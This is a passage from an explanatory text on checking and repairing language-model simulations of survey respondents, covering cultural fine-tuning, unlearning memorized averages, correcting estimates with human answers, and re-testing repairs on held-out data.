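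The choice of training examples matters too. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models towards German or Mexican culture, using World Values Survey questions other than their four test questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mexican fine-tuning moved the average distribution 0.037 closer to the real Mexican one, but German fine-tuning moved it 0.087 further from the real German one.

Neither version made the differences between groups more accurate. The score for variation between groups, where 1 is correct, fell from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico and from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany. The measure of which groups resemble each other hardly changed. The target answers in the training examples came from national totals, so they contained no information about how groups within a country differ. In a small test on one model, training on whole distributions preserved more of the differences between groups,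 but the training sets also differed in other ways.

#### Unlearning

*Unlearning* is further training that makes a model less able to reproduce chosen material. Dalloul and Pfeifer used it to try to make Llama-3.1-8B forget official inflation figures and published survey averages. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to predict those figures as badly as possible. The other, negative preference optimization, treats them as replies that raters rejected.

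| | Original model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers equal to the most common one | 92% | 24% | 37% |
| Answers more than 3 points away from it | 0% | 43% | 43% |

In the New York Fed's survey, 44% of people were more than 3 points from the most common answer, so both methods restored the share of distant answers almost exactly. The distributions were still somewhat too concentrated and leaned towards higher inflation. The better method, gradient ascent, also put the demographic groups in the wrong order, for example by giving college graduates the highest average expectation. When the researchers repeated the exercise with questions from a different inflation experiment, the model tuned by negative preference optimization no longer came close to the human answers.

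These results support the idea that memorized averages narrow the answers, but they don't isolate that cause. Both methods also trained the model on individual survey answers to preserve its general abilities. Some of the added variety may therefore come from learning those answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A fairer test would compare the unlearned models with a model given only the survey training.

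### Correcting an estimate with human answers

A researcher who needs only one figure, such as an average or a percentage, can correct that figure without changing the model. Suppose 50% of 10,000 synthetic respondents answer yes to a question. The researcher also asks 100 real people, and 46 say yes, but the model predicted yes for 52 of the same 100. The model overstated the share by 6 points in this group, so the corrected estimate for the whole population is 50 − 6 = 44%.

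Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a more general version,

estimate = λ × (average of N synthetic answers) + average of (y − λŷ) over n real people,

where y is a person's real answer and ŷ is the model's prediction for that person. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which gives the calculation above. The method chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

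One study estimated average calorie intake and the average answers to two opinion questions, using four small models and 100 real people per question. Before correction, the average errors of four ways of generating the answers ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. Using random answers for the opinion questions and the previous day's intake for calories gave an average error of 24%. After correction, the errors were between 2.8% and 5.4%.

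Most of that improvement came from the human answers. The chosen weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the model's answers had little influence. On average, adding the synthetic data improved precision as much as collecting 1 to 7% more human answers would have. The best case was 14%, equivalent to asking 114 people instead of 100. Setting λ to 1 gave less precise estimates than using the human answers alone.

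Correcting the overall average can also make a group's average less accurate. In one test on the calorie data, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Krsteski and colleagues point out that the correction leaves every generated record unchanged. If a health ministry corrected the mean in example A, its data file would still contain nobody with a score of 4 or lower.

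The ministry could correct the share of low scores directly by counting each person as 1 if they score 4 or lower and 0 otherwise. But the model in example A predicts 0 for everyone, so the formula reduces to the share among the real people. With 100 of them, the estimate would be about 14% with a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as without the model. Correction reduces the number of human answers needed only when the model can predict some of the differences between people.

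### Testing again after a repair

Any repair can fix the statistic it targets and leave the other faults in place. The simplest example is to stretch the generated scores in example A away from their mean by a factor of 2.19/0.78 ≈ 2.8, so that their standard deviation matches the real one. After rounding to whole scores, 5s become 2s, 6s become 5s, 7s stay 7s, and 8s become 10s.

| | Real | Generated | After stretching |
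|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.70 |
| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Scores of 4 or lower | 14% | 0% | 5% |
| Share of the most common answer | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| Effective number of answers | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Share scoring 8 | 22% | 17% | 0% |
| KS distance | – | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Total variation distance | – | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The spread ratio is now almost right, and without rounding it would be exactly 1. But half of the generated answers are still 7, none are 8, the most common real answer, and the KS distance hasn't changed. Stretching also multiplies every difference between group averages by 2.8 before rounding, so a difference that was correct would become far too large. The checker therefore has to rerun every check after a repair, including those the generated data passed before it.

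The checks also need reference data that were not used in the repair. In this example, the stretching factor came from the real standard deviation, so a good spread ratio on the same data is guaranteed and is not evidence that the repair worked. The hip-fracture study had a milder form of this problem, because the researchers tested the synthetic patients against the same 1,000 records that had supplied the statistics in the prompt. Correction with human answers also needs data that were not used to train the model, so Krsteski and colleagues had to divide their human answers between fine-tuning and correction. With 1,000 answers, the error was smallest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

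If the repaired model will answer new questions, the checker has to hold out whole questions or studies, not just respondents. Ahn and colleagues show how much this matters with a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. It predicted 7.6% of the variation around the question averages in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it had not seen. An ordinary model without that training predicted 1.8% in the same 40.

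Splitting the real data between repair and testing leaves fewer real answers for the test. If the ministry used 500 of its 1,000 real respondents for the repair and kept 500 for testing, the top of the noise band for the Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.20 to about 0.25 points. The ministry should recalculate the noise band for the smaller sample but keep the tolerances it set for its intended use.
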